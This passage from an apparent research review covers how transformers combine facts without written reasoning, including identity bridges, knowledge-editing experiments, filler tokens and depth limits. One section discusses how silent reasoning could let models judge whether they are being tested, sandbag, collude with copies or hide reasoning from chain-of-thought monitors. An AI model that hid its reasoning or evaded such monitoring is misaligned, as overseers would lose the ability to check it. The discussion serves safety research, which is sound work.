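In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested the conjecture about form with a small change to the training data. They trained models from scratch on single facts, without any two-hop questions, and the models failed to combine the facts.

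They then used patching to examine the bridge, b. They ran a model on the first fact, took the hidden state that produces b, and inserted it in place of b in a question about the second fact. If the model treated that hidden state as equivalent to b, it should have answered correctly, but it failed completely.

The remedy was to add another kind of training example, in which the input and the correct output are both b. The researchers call this the identity bridge. In the simplest version of the task, which has only one first relation, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to nearly 100%. When they kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

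This looks like strong support for the conjecture, but the models were not necessarily doing two lookups. The researchers got similar results from a much simpler model, which adds up one row of scores for each input token and outputs the token with the highest total. For subject a, relations r1 and r2, and a possible answer c, the score is:

score(c) = W[a, c] + W[r1, c] + W[r2, c]

The two relations determine what kind of entity the output should be, such as a city, but they don't favour one city over another. The model therefore gives the right answer only if the subject's own row, W[a, ·], favours it. That row links the subject directly to the answer, and a plain sum has no step in which the model could look up the bridge.

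The identity examples create this link indirectly. With them, the row for b must give high scores to both b, because of the identity example, and c, because of the second fact. The row for a must give b a high score because of the first fact. Gradient descent tends to find tables whose rows share patterns, so it raises b's score in a's row by reusing the pattern from b's row, which also raises c's score. Without the identity examples, a's row gives a high score to b and b's row gives one only to c, so the two rows have no pattern to share. Lin and colleagues prove that for the simplest version of the task, with enough entities, the right answer gets the highest score when training includes the identity examples, but not when it omits them.

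They call this solution a shortcut, and it becomes less reliable as the task gets more complex. When they raised the number of first relations from one to nine, so that each subject had more possible answers, accuracy fell in the simple model, in GPT-2 and in three newer architectures. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy in GPT-2. These changes also moved the hidden state for "a, r1" closer to the one for b, as the conjecture about form would require.

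The researchers looked for the same shortcut in pretrained models. After fine-tuning a model on single facts about novels and their authors, they left the author out of the prompt and asked which city the novel "was born" in. The author's birthplace became more probable, especially on questions where the model could now combine the two facts. Biran and colleagues checked for shortcuts in a similar way with the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is". But a model might also interpret the odd question as being about the author, then look up the author and the birthplace in turn, so the result can't rule out two-step reasoning.

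Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining already supplies identity bridges, since it teaches models to copy text. This might help explain why a new fact combines with an old one. It explains the couples experiment less convincingly, because all the names there were single tokens such as "Hay". LLaMA can already copy such words, but it still couldn't use Hay as a bridge.

### When an edited fact doesn't spread

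The most detailed evidence on form in full-sized models comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. An edited model typically repeats the new fact without drawing its consequences. MQuAKE, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, was designed to measure this failure.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) describes a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on the false statement that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, the model answered "Latvia". On other questions, such edited models answer as if the edit had never happened. After the model learned that gelato comes from Portugal, it still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

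Accuracy depends on which of the two facts is new. If the second fact is new, the answer is the word that fine-tuning has just trained the model to output, and plain fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% of these questions right. If the first fact is new, the answer is something the model already knew about the new bridge, and accuracy is only about 30%. Shi collected 213 questions of this second type. The edited models could state 97% to 100% of the new facts, and the original models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, so missing knowledge explains few of the failures.

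Extra practice with reasoning didn't help. CaKE, an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model, scored 27% to 34% on the three models tested, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

AlphaEdit, another editing method, writes the new fact into the early MLPs at the position of the subject's name. In Qwen2.5, it answered 58% of questions correctly when the first fact was new, but only 9% when the second fact was new. The storage explanation predicts this pattern because the early MLPs have already run by the time the bridge appears. The form explanation also predicts it, if the edit works only when the text names the subject. Shi favours the form explanation, but the scores fit both.

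### The reading window

To find the layers in which the second hop uses its bridge, Shi inserted a correct bridge at different depths:

1. Give the unedited model a sentence such as "This is about Japan" and record the hidden state of "Japan".
2. Give it a two-hop question that describes Japan without naming it, for example as the country of which a certain person is a citizen.
3. At one layer, replace the hidden state at the end of this description with the recorded one, and see whether the model answers correctly.

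In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the replacement worked best at layers 2 to 10. It raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country directly. These figures are low because the test includes questions whose second fact the model may not have learned. At late layers the replacement had almost no effect. The pattern was similar in LLaMA 3 8B, where the best layers were 0 to 10, and in Qwen3 8B, where they were 6 to 12.

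This is direct evidence that the bridge entity can become available too late for the second hop to use it. The inserted state represents the right entity in a form that the model itself produces when it processes the name, but the model still cannot use it if it is inserted near the top layers. A late state may also differ in form, because the model may already be computing its prediction for the word after "Japan". Its late representation of the country could therefore be harder to use for reasons other than timing.

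To test how long the model keeps using the bridge, Shi blocked all later positions from attending to it from a chosen layer onwards. Qwen2.5 kept 99% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24, and 86% when it began at layer 22. So the second hop has to start reading the bridge early, and continues until about layer 24. Blocking attention from the early layers onwards removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers across the three models. The other answers did not depend on reading the bridge at that position, perhaps because the model used a shortcut or worked out the bridge elsewhere.

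### Making the new bridge readable

Plain fine-tuning often fails to update the bridge entity in the hidden state that the second hop uses. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, Shi measured whether the hidden state at the end of the description was closer to the new entity or the old one. It was closer to the new entity in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. In the gelato example, the model can say "Portugal" when asked directly, but the hidden state that the second hop uses may still represent Italy.

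Replacing this one state repaired many of the answers. Inserting the model's own representation of the new entity at a suitable layer raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting a representation of the old entity or an unrelated one never gave more than 20%. The second lookup can therefore still work after fine-tuning if it receives the right input.

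The proposed training method, LEGIBLE, builds this repair into the weights. Besides the usual training on sentences that state the new fact, it adds a term for the bridge:

bridge loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the state that the original model forms at the same layer when it reads "This is about Latvia". The loss is zero when h and e are identical. Another term keeps the hidden states for the same descriptions of three other people from changing, so that the model doesn't treat them as Latvian too. The method uses the layer where the second hop finishes reading, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5, and it needs no two-hop training questions.

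The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. The second column is the unedited model's score on the same chains with the original facts. The last two columns use a stricter score, in which an answer is wrong if it also names the bridge or the old answer.

| Model | Original facts | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Fine-tuning (strict) | LEGIBLE (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 71% | 15% | 50% |
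| LLaMA 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% | 11% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% | 21% | 53% |

The models combined facts written by this method more often than they combined facts from pretraining. This also held in a 14-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from 38% to 78%, compared with 61% for facts from pretraining. After an edit, though, Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of the other facts it had known about the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning and 98% after AlphaEdit.

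Two checks suggest that LEGIBLE's gain doesn't come from extra practice with the descriptions it trains on, even though they describe the same entities the test asks about. About three quarters of the test questions don't contain any of the trained descriptions word for word, and Qwen2.5 still answered 69% of them correctly. Shi also kept the descriptions, the layer and the strength of the loss the same and changed only the target e. Across the three models, accuracy was 22% to 23% when the target was the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, and 25% to 27% when it was the vector that represents the name at the bottom of the network. Both are below plain fine-tuning, so the benefit depends on which state the bridge is trained to match.

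These results support the idea that form matters, but they don't quite fit a simple contrast between output and input. One alternative target was the state in which the model is about to repeat a name it has just read. This state is ready for output, yet it worked nearly as well as LEGIBLE in Qwen2.5, at 67%, so a state can be fit for output and still be readable by the second hop. The failure after fine-tuning also looks more like an old entity still being in place than a new entity being in the wrong form.

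When Qwen2.5 was asked directly for a book's author, a fact from pretraining, the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens in 78% of cases. When a two-hop question only described the author as "the person who wrote" the book, this happened in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. Inserting the model's own representation of the author at layer 8 raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39%.

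If the author were present in a consistently different format, a fixed conversion should have the same effect. Shi used half of the authors to fit a linear map from the states at the end of the description to the states for reading the name. The map didn't help on the other half, where accuracy was between 23% and 27%. The difference in format may be too complicated for a linear map to capture, or the model may often fail to retrieve the author at the end of the description.

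### Two new facts remain untested

The study is subtitled *Lifting the Two-Hop Curse*, but its tests of combining facts use only one new fact. That includes the test on data from Balesni and colleagues, which used their version with one invented and one natural fact. In that test, LEGIBLE raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B from 17% to 49%. The model reached 67% when the question named the bridge, so it now combined most of what it knew.

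The MQuAKE tests do include some questions where both facts are new, and the models answered 85% to 89% of them after training with LEGIBLE. But the answer to these questions is again a word that the model has just learned to output. Each case also had its own small set of added weights, trained only on that case, so the model had few other new words to choose from. The model could therefore reach this accuracy without going through the bridge.

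The couples experiment is harder because one model had to learn all the facts and the bridges were also invented. Nobody knows yet whether a readable bridge would be enough there.

### Telling the two causes apart

A late bridge and an unreadable bridge can lead to the same wrong answer. In both cases, the second lookup fails and the model may simply output the bridge. This happened in 25% to 56% of the errors that models made on the 213 questions after fine-tuning or CaKE. Wrong answers alone can't show which cause was at work, but the two explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

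| Intervention | If the bridge is too late | If the bridge is unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model's own bridge state into a lower layer | Helps | Doesn't help |
| In the layer where the bridge forms, replace it with the state from reading its name | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Insert the state from reading its name into a lower layer | Helps | Helps |

Back-patching is the first of these, so its successes are evidence for lateness, though the doubts about how many layer pairs the researchers tried still apply. Shi's repairs are closest to the third. They supply an entity that is both readable and early, which explains why they work so well but also means they can't show which of the two causes is responsible. The second would be the most informative, but it requires finding the layer where the bridge forms for each question. If the bridge never forms, as seems common after fine-tuning,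 neither explanation applies and the problem lies in the first hop.

The two causes also depend on each other. Whether a bridge is late depends on where the model stores the second fact, and a copy of that fact in higher layers gives the model more time to find the bridge. But the copy helps only if it responds to the form the bridge takes in those layers. The small models had no higher-layer copy of the unpractised facts, while LLaMA in the restricted-layer experiment had one that perhaps couldn't respond to the bridge.

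Researchers could test this directly by repeating the restricted-layer training while also training the hidden state for "Russ's spouse" to match the one the model produces for "Hay". Balesni and colleagues tried two bridge losses with other targets, and both did worse than plain fine-tuning in Shi's comparison.

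## How well models answer multi-hop questions without written reasoning

A model may get a two-hop question wrong because it does not know one of the facts, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well it combines the facts it knows. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, a measure that excludes these cases. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly.

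Suppose a model knows both facts for 600 of 1,000 two-hop questions and gets 240 of those 600 right. Then:

compositionality gap = (600 − 240) / 600 = 60%

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

### Removing the shortcuts

Some of the 240 right answers may come from shortcuts. If 150 do and we drop those questions, the model has combined its facts in only 90 of the remaining 450, and the gap rises to 80%.

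Shortcuts are common. Press and colleagues had used questions about celebrities, such as what the capital is of the country a celebrity comes from. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked these questions against a public training corpus. For 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document.

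The SOCRATES dataset is meant to exclude questions that a model can answer without combining the two facts. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate answer, or bridge, is 1984, and the final answer is the United States. But a model could also answer correctly because Johansson is American, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

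To deal with the first kind of shortcut, the researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from six training corpora and dropped every question whose source and target entities appeared in the same document under any of their names. This reduced the set from about 100,000 questions to 7,232. To deal with guessing, they removed parts of each prompt, as Biran and colleagues had done. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote down the bridge or listed several candidates.

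They tested 41 models. The table shows how often the two best ones combined facts they knew, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The last column is low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country as the bridge, so the high scores come from a small sample. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it combined 92.8% of the facts it knew, and the type of bridge made much less difference.

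Both types of question take two lookups, so the number of hops can't explain the contrast. The first hop seems to be part of the problem. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes could decode the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The second hop also differs, because most country questions ask for a national anthem or a country code, while most year questions ask who won that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about them together or already combined.

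On a similar mix of questions without the filtering, the models appeared to combine facts about three times as often. Still, a few successes look like genuine latent reasoning. The training data of OLMo 7B is public, so the researchers could confirm that source and target never appeared together in it. Among 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point. In 12 of those cases, it learned the single facts before the combination.

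### Exposure during pretraining

Karmim and colleagues directly tested whether including combined facts in the training text matters. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer, four other attributes, one friend and one enemy. Small models learned a biography of every person. For one group of people, the pretraining text also included statements that chain two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The others appeared only in single facts.

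Without chained statements, the models recalled about 97% of the single facts and answered about 1% of the two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding training text. Chained statements that left out the friend's name raised two-hop accuracy for the first group to 54%, or to 71% when written in a compact database format. The best mixture reached 76%. Statements that named the friend had almost no effect on their own (2%), so training on written-out steps did not teach the models to do the steps without writing them. For the second group, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under all nine conditions.

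Even the 76% may not reflect reasoning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the test questions, but the pretraining data did contain two-hop statements about the same people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

The failure on the second group matches what Wang and colleagues found with facts that never appeared in two-hop questions during training. However, both studies used small models and invented data. Ordinary text may provide the necessary training in ways these datasets do not, for instance through long documents that discuss many related facts.

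### Chains of unrelated facts

Larger models can combine facts that hardly any text would connect. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published tests on questions that require this, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) later built on them. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

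Every chain starts from a number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's seats in the US House of Representatives. The number is then used to identify an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of a prize in a particular year. A third hop might ask for the state's official flower or the prizewinner's date of birth. Greenblatt chose the templates so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

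Missing knowledge explains very few errors here. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Immediate answers were much worse:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These results use whichever extra prompt text helped most, usually a long count or several copies of the question. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so the ability doesn't improve with every release. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

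The drop at four hops is steeper than a constant error rate per hop would predict. Gemini 3 Pro kept 57% of its accuracy when a third hop was added. If it had kept 57% again, it would have scored about 19% on four hops. Running out of usable layers would produce such a drop, but so would harder individual hops. The published four-hop examples all pass through a county count or a birth date, which models may recall less readily.

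The Gemini figures are also somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

### Recalling facts in parallel

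A longer chain requires a model to recall more facts and take more steps in sequence. To separate these two demands, Greenblatt asked models to add several unrelated numbers, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A model can recall all the numbers at the same time, and only the addition depends on the results. Models did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of facts, though by less than he had expected.

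A sharper comparison is between asking a model for the sum of two numerical facts and asking it for the element whose atomic number is that sum, which requires an extra lookup.

| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

The harder version drew its questions from the same kinds of facts, except that it left out starting facts about atomic numbers. Opus 4.5 could usually find the sum, and it knows the elements by number, but it could rarely use the sum to look up the matching element.

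If the model computes the sum in late layers, few layers remain for looking up the element, which would explain this result well. Intermediate results also emerged late in the three-step calculation that Gurnee and colleagues studied in the same model. Another possible explanation is that the sum is in a form the model can output but can't use to look up an element. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from these scores.

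In another test, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as one listing the order in which states joined the union. With the problem and tables repeated, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It therefore has enough layers for four simple steps. But matching entries in a table is easier than recalling facts from weights, and it doesn't depend on which layers store the facts.

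### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens are text with no useful content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between a question and the model's answer. They raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, performed the same on common question-answering and maths benchmarks with or without filler. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model in which Greenblatt found a measurable gain from filler or repetition. On 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, filler that counted to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well.

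A commenter suggested that the instructions might be responsible, since the prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space to work on the problem. Greenblatt then called the filler numbers "distractor tokens" instead, and accuracy stayed at 51%. With no explanation of the numbers, accuracy was 50%.

Fixed filler, like any other text added to the prompt, adds positions but does not change the serial depth, which is the longest possible chain of computations. If filler lets a model answer a question, the model must therefore already have had enough layers to compute the answer. Filler raised Gemini's two-hop score by 14 points, about a quarter of the 54 points separating it from a perfect score. For those questions at least, the number of layers was not the only obstacle. Without filler, the model may have lacked room to keep several results separate, or a second chance at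 a lookup that often fails.

Repeating the question works about as well as adding filler, and often better in weaker models. Five copies of the maths problem also brought Opus 4.5 to 51%. Repetition has an advantage over filler dots because tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. The model can therefore process a name in the second copy using information about what the question asks. Like filler, repetition leaves the number of layers unchanged.

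### Intermediate results in the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at the filler positions. They used four kinds of question, all with intermediate values that a researcher can check.

| Task | DeepSeek V3: without → with filler | Kimi K2: without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported |
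| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in the answer to another question | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The largest gains came on a task with several equations, each depending on the one before it. This is surprising if filler adds no depth, and it suggests that the models were not fully using the depth they had. Filler before the question didn't help, and scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones.

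When filler dots are present, the answer position attends less to the question and more to the dots. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the question's share of the answer position's attention fell from about 16% to 3–4%, while 100 dots received 18%. The dots attended to the question and to one another.

When DeepSeek V3 added two numbers it had to recall, the logit lens showed the first number near the start of the filler dots and the second further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were typically still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

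The researchers also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as without it, but were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This pattern would be expected if filler adds width but not depth, though the comparison covers one task in one model and relies on a visual summary of the data.

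To find out whether the answer depends on these values, the researchers swapped the stored keys and values at the filler positions between pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the swap raised the other prompt's answer from about 96th to 11th among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the task with two facts, 12 positions where the first number was often readable accounted for 93% of the effect, while the other 41 had little influence. The model therefore uses what it computes at the dots, but it probably also gets information from elsewhere, since most answers did not switch.

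Finally, Brauer and colleagues tried to recover the hidden values without knowing the question. They collected the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest across the filler positions and gave the list to another language model. Its top two guesses contained the right intermediate values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered examples. Simply taking the two highest-ranked tokens worked in 35% to 85%. The second model relied partly on related words, such as the names of elements. Its success rate on DeepSeek's sums of two facts fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed all words from the list.

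### How long a task a model can do without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues test a wider range of silent reasoning than chains of facts. They use 43 benchmarks in maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer.

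They express the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. They fitted a curve of this general form to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is one half.

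GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

Some of the human times were measured, but for many benchmarks the team used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. As a check, they measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve a question. On this scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days.

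A task that takes a person three minutes may require far fewer consecutive steps from a model. A person does arithmetic one operation at a time and may need a while to remember a fact, whereas a model can do much of this in parallel. The benchmarks also include some questions that only test recall. A model with a horizon of several minutes can therefore still fail on a chain of facts that a knowledgeable person would follow in much less time.

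### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well beyond the earlier results on chains of facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes an informal test of 24 newly written prompts, each attempted at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for any answer.

One set of prompts shows how accuracy changes as the chain gets longer. The shortest prompt is a single question that requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer prompts replace "Belgrade" with a description, so the model must first identify the city.

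| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city along the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

According to the post, Astra's limit is roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's is two to three. The step from the Danube to Ulm adds little difficulty, perhaps because the city and the river are so closely associated that this hardly counts as a separate lookup. The hop counts are rough because they come from a small number of prompts, and the table shows ones the tester found especially instructive.

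The same post cites early indications that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is about 30 minutes. That would put Astra years ahead of the trend Ward and colleagues estimated.

Unlike a standard transformer, Astra runs some of its layers more than once in a forward pass. This could increase its serial depth, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. If so, Astra handles more hops than earlier models mainly because it makes better use of a similar depth.

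One hypothesis in the post about Astra is that repeated layers give the model several chances to look up a stored fact. This would help if the late-bridge explanation is right, because a bridge that appears after the relevant layer has run could still reach that layer on the next repeat. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. Comparing models that differ only in their number of repeats would help settle the question.

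### Consequences for reading written reasoning

Balesni and colleagues first saw a safety benefit in models' failure to combine facts without written reasoning. That benefit no longer holds for short chains of familiar facts.

The results measure what models can do silently, not what they actually hide. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term plans, such as deciding to collude with other copies of the model. Their estimate is a lower bound, because a model might perform better with other prompts or learn to encode reasoning in harmless-looking text.

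Chains of facts like the one from Tesla to radon may make planning without written reasoning look harder than it is. A model deciding whether to underperform on a test would use facts that are much more closely related, and many of them might already be in its prompt.

Developers use limits on silent reasoning in their safety arguments. Anthropic listed "limited opaque reasoning" among the claims in one of its risk reports, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats opaque reasoning as a capability relevant to risk. Written reasoning can also become less reliable for other reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

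Reading hidden states could recover some of what the text leaves out. Brauer and colleagues' method works when the hidden step is a number or a name and the model isn't trying to conceal it. An intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, and a model could learn to compute in ways the logit lens doesn't detect.

Astra's repeated layers have added to the concern. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' worry that more of the model's reasoning now happens outside the text, and OpenAI's reply that it limited the looping for this reason. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure of how much unwritten sequential computation an architecture allows, so that companies can disclose it. This measure would show a large change in architecture, but not the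 gains from filler tokens, which leave depth unchanged. If Pachocki's description is right, the measure would also have given little warning of Astra's longer chains.

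## Layers, loops and the theoretical limits on hops

A network with a fixed number of layers can only do a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, so some chains of facts should be too long for it to follow. Theorists have proved versions of this claim, but none of the proofs gives a useful limit, because the limits for a hundred-layer network are far above the handful of hops at which current models fail. Experiments on small models suggest that training and the placement of facts make models fail well before these limits. Several new designs can follow more hops because they pass results from late layers back to early ones.

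### Fixed depth and the class TC0

Complexity theorists describe sequential work with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of that length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

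In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought, provided its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains how this limits chains of lookups. In a world of five entities where every relation rearranges the five, a question can name a starting entity and k relations to apply in turn. For a suitable choice of relations, answering it is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that TC0 doesn't contain all of NC1, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough for every k.

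This result implies very little about two hops in a network of a hundred layers. A fixed depth can be two layers or a million, so the result doesn't establish the number of hops k at which a given network fails. Any finite set of questions, including every two-hop question about Wikidata, is also in TC0, because a circuit can contain a table of the answers.

Yao and colleagues point to proofs that a single layer has trouble composing two functions, but these proofs don't show how many layers a longer composition needs. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a trade-off between depth and width for networks with several layers. However, their task is harder than following a chain of facts, because each function takes a second argument from elsewhere in the prompt.

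### Eight hops by repeated doubling

When the facts are in the prompt, a network can follow a chain with far fewer layers than hops. The small transformer that Guo and colleagues trained followed its chain one step per layer, so k hops would take k + 1 layers, or nine layers for eight hops. A faster method joins neighbouring facts in parallel, and each round of joining doubles the length of the links.

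Suppose a prompt contains eight facts that lead from A to B, from B to C and so on up to I, listed in reverse order, and asks where A leads after eight steps. A model can attend only to earlier text, and in this order each fact comes after the one that continues it. The table shows the links that matter for the answer.

| Layer | Links available after this layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
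| 2 | A→C, C→E, E→G, G→I |
| 3 | A→E, E→I |
| 4 | A→I |
| 5 | The question finds the link that starts at A and outputs I |

In layer 1, each fact's position collects its own two entities. In layer 2, the position that holds A→B looks for a link starting at B, finds B→C, and stores A→C. The other positions do the same at the same time. Two more doublings complete the chain, so eight hops take five layers. In general, if k is a power of two:

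layers = log₂ k + 2

With doubling, a chain of 1,024 hops would take 12 layers, compared with 1,025 layers one step at a time. The five-entity problem also allows doubling, because any series of rearrangements of five things amounts to a single rearrangement. A hundred layers would therefore be enough to handle chains longer than any prompt.

A network that could use this method may not learn it. Guo and colleagues' two-hop experiment can't show which method networks tend to learn for longer chains, because both formulas give three layers when k = 2. Claude Opus 4.5 answered most four-hop questions when the prompt contained the tables it needed, but its scores don't show how it found the answers.

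### Why facts in the weights are different

Doubling saves layers because the network can work on the second half of a chain before finishing the first half. The fact linking E to F has its own position in the prompt, so the network can extend it from there without information about the question's starting point, A.

A fact stored in the weights has no position in the prompt. An MLP retrieves Lennon's spouse only when it receives a hidden state that represents Lennon, and that state doesn't exist until the first hop is complete. The model can't start in the middle of the chain because it hasn't yet computed which entity is there.

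The model could instead merge "performer" and "spouse" into a single function that maps every song to its performer's spouse, and apply that function once the song is identified. With five entities, such a function fits easily into a hidden state. With a million entities, writing out an arbitrary function takes about 20 million bits (one million answers of 20 bits each), whereas a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds about 65,000 bits. The model could store the combined relation in its weights, much as people know "grandmother" without thinking of "mother's mother". But it would then have memorised the two-hop answers, and the number of combinations to memorise multiplies with every hop.

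Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case. Their questions have the form "Who is the r_k of the … of the r_1 of e?", with the entity e at the end. The relations come before e, so the hidden states at their positions can't depend on it. Information about the relations can reach the last few positions only through attention, which can carry a limited number of bits. With L layers, H attention heads per layer, d numbers in each hidden state and p bits per number, this limit is 4LHdp bits.

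The researchers then construct a pair of relations whose chains of length k produce at least (3/2)^k different functions. To tell that many functions apart, the last positions need more than k/2 bits, so:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

If the rest of the network stays the same, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to k, the number of hops. The proof assumes that attention weights don't depend on the entity in the question. Yao and colleagues think this is reasonable because they see no obvious way such a dependence would help, but they could not prove the bound without this assumption.

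The bound is also extremely loose. For a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads, 768 numbers per hidden state and 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the inequality for a chain of a million hops. The theorem shows how depth must grow in the worst case, but it can't explain a failure at three hops.

### How data and depth grow with hops

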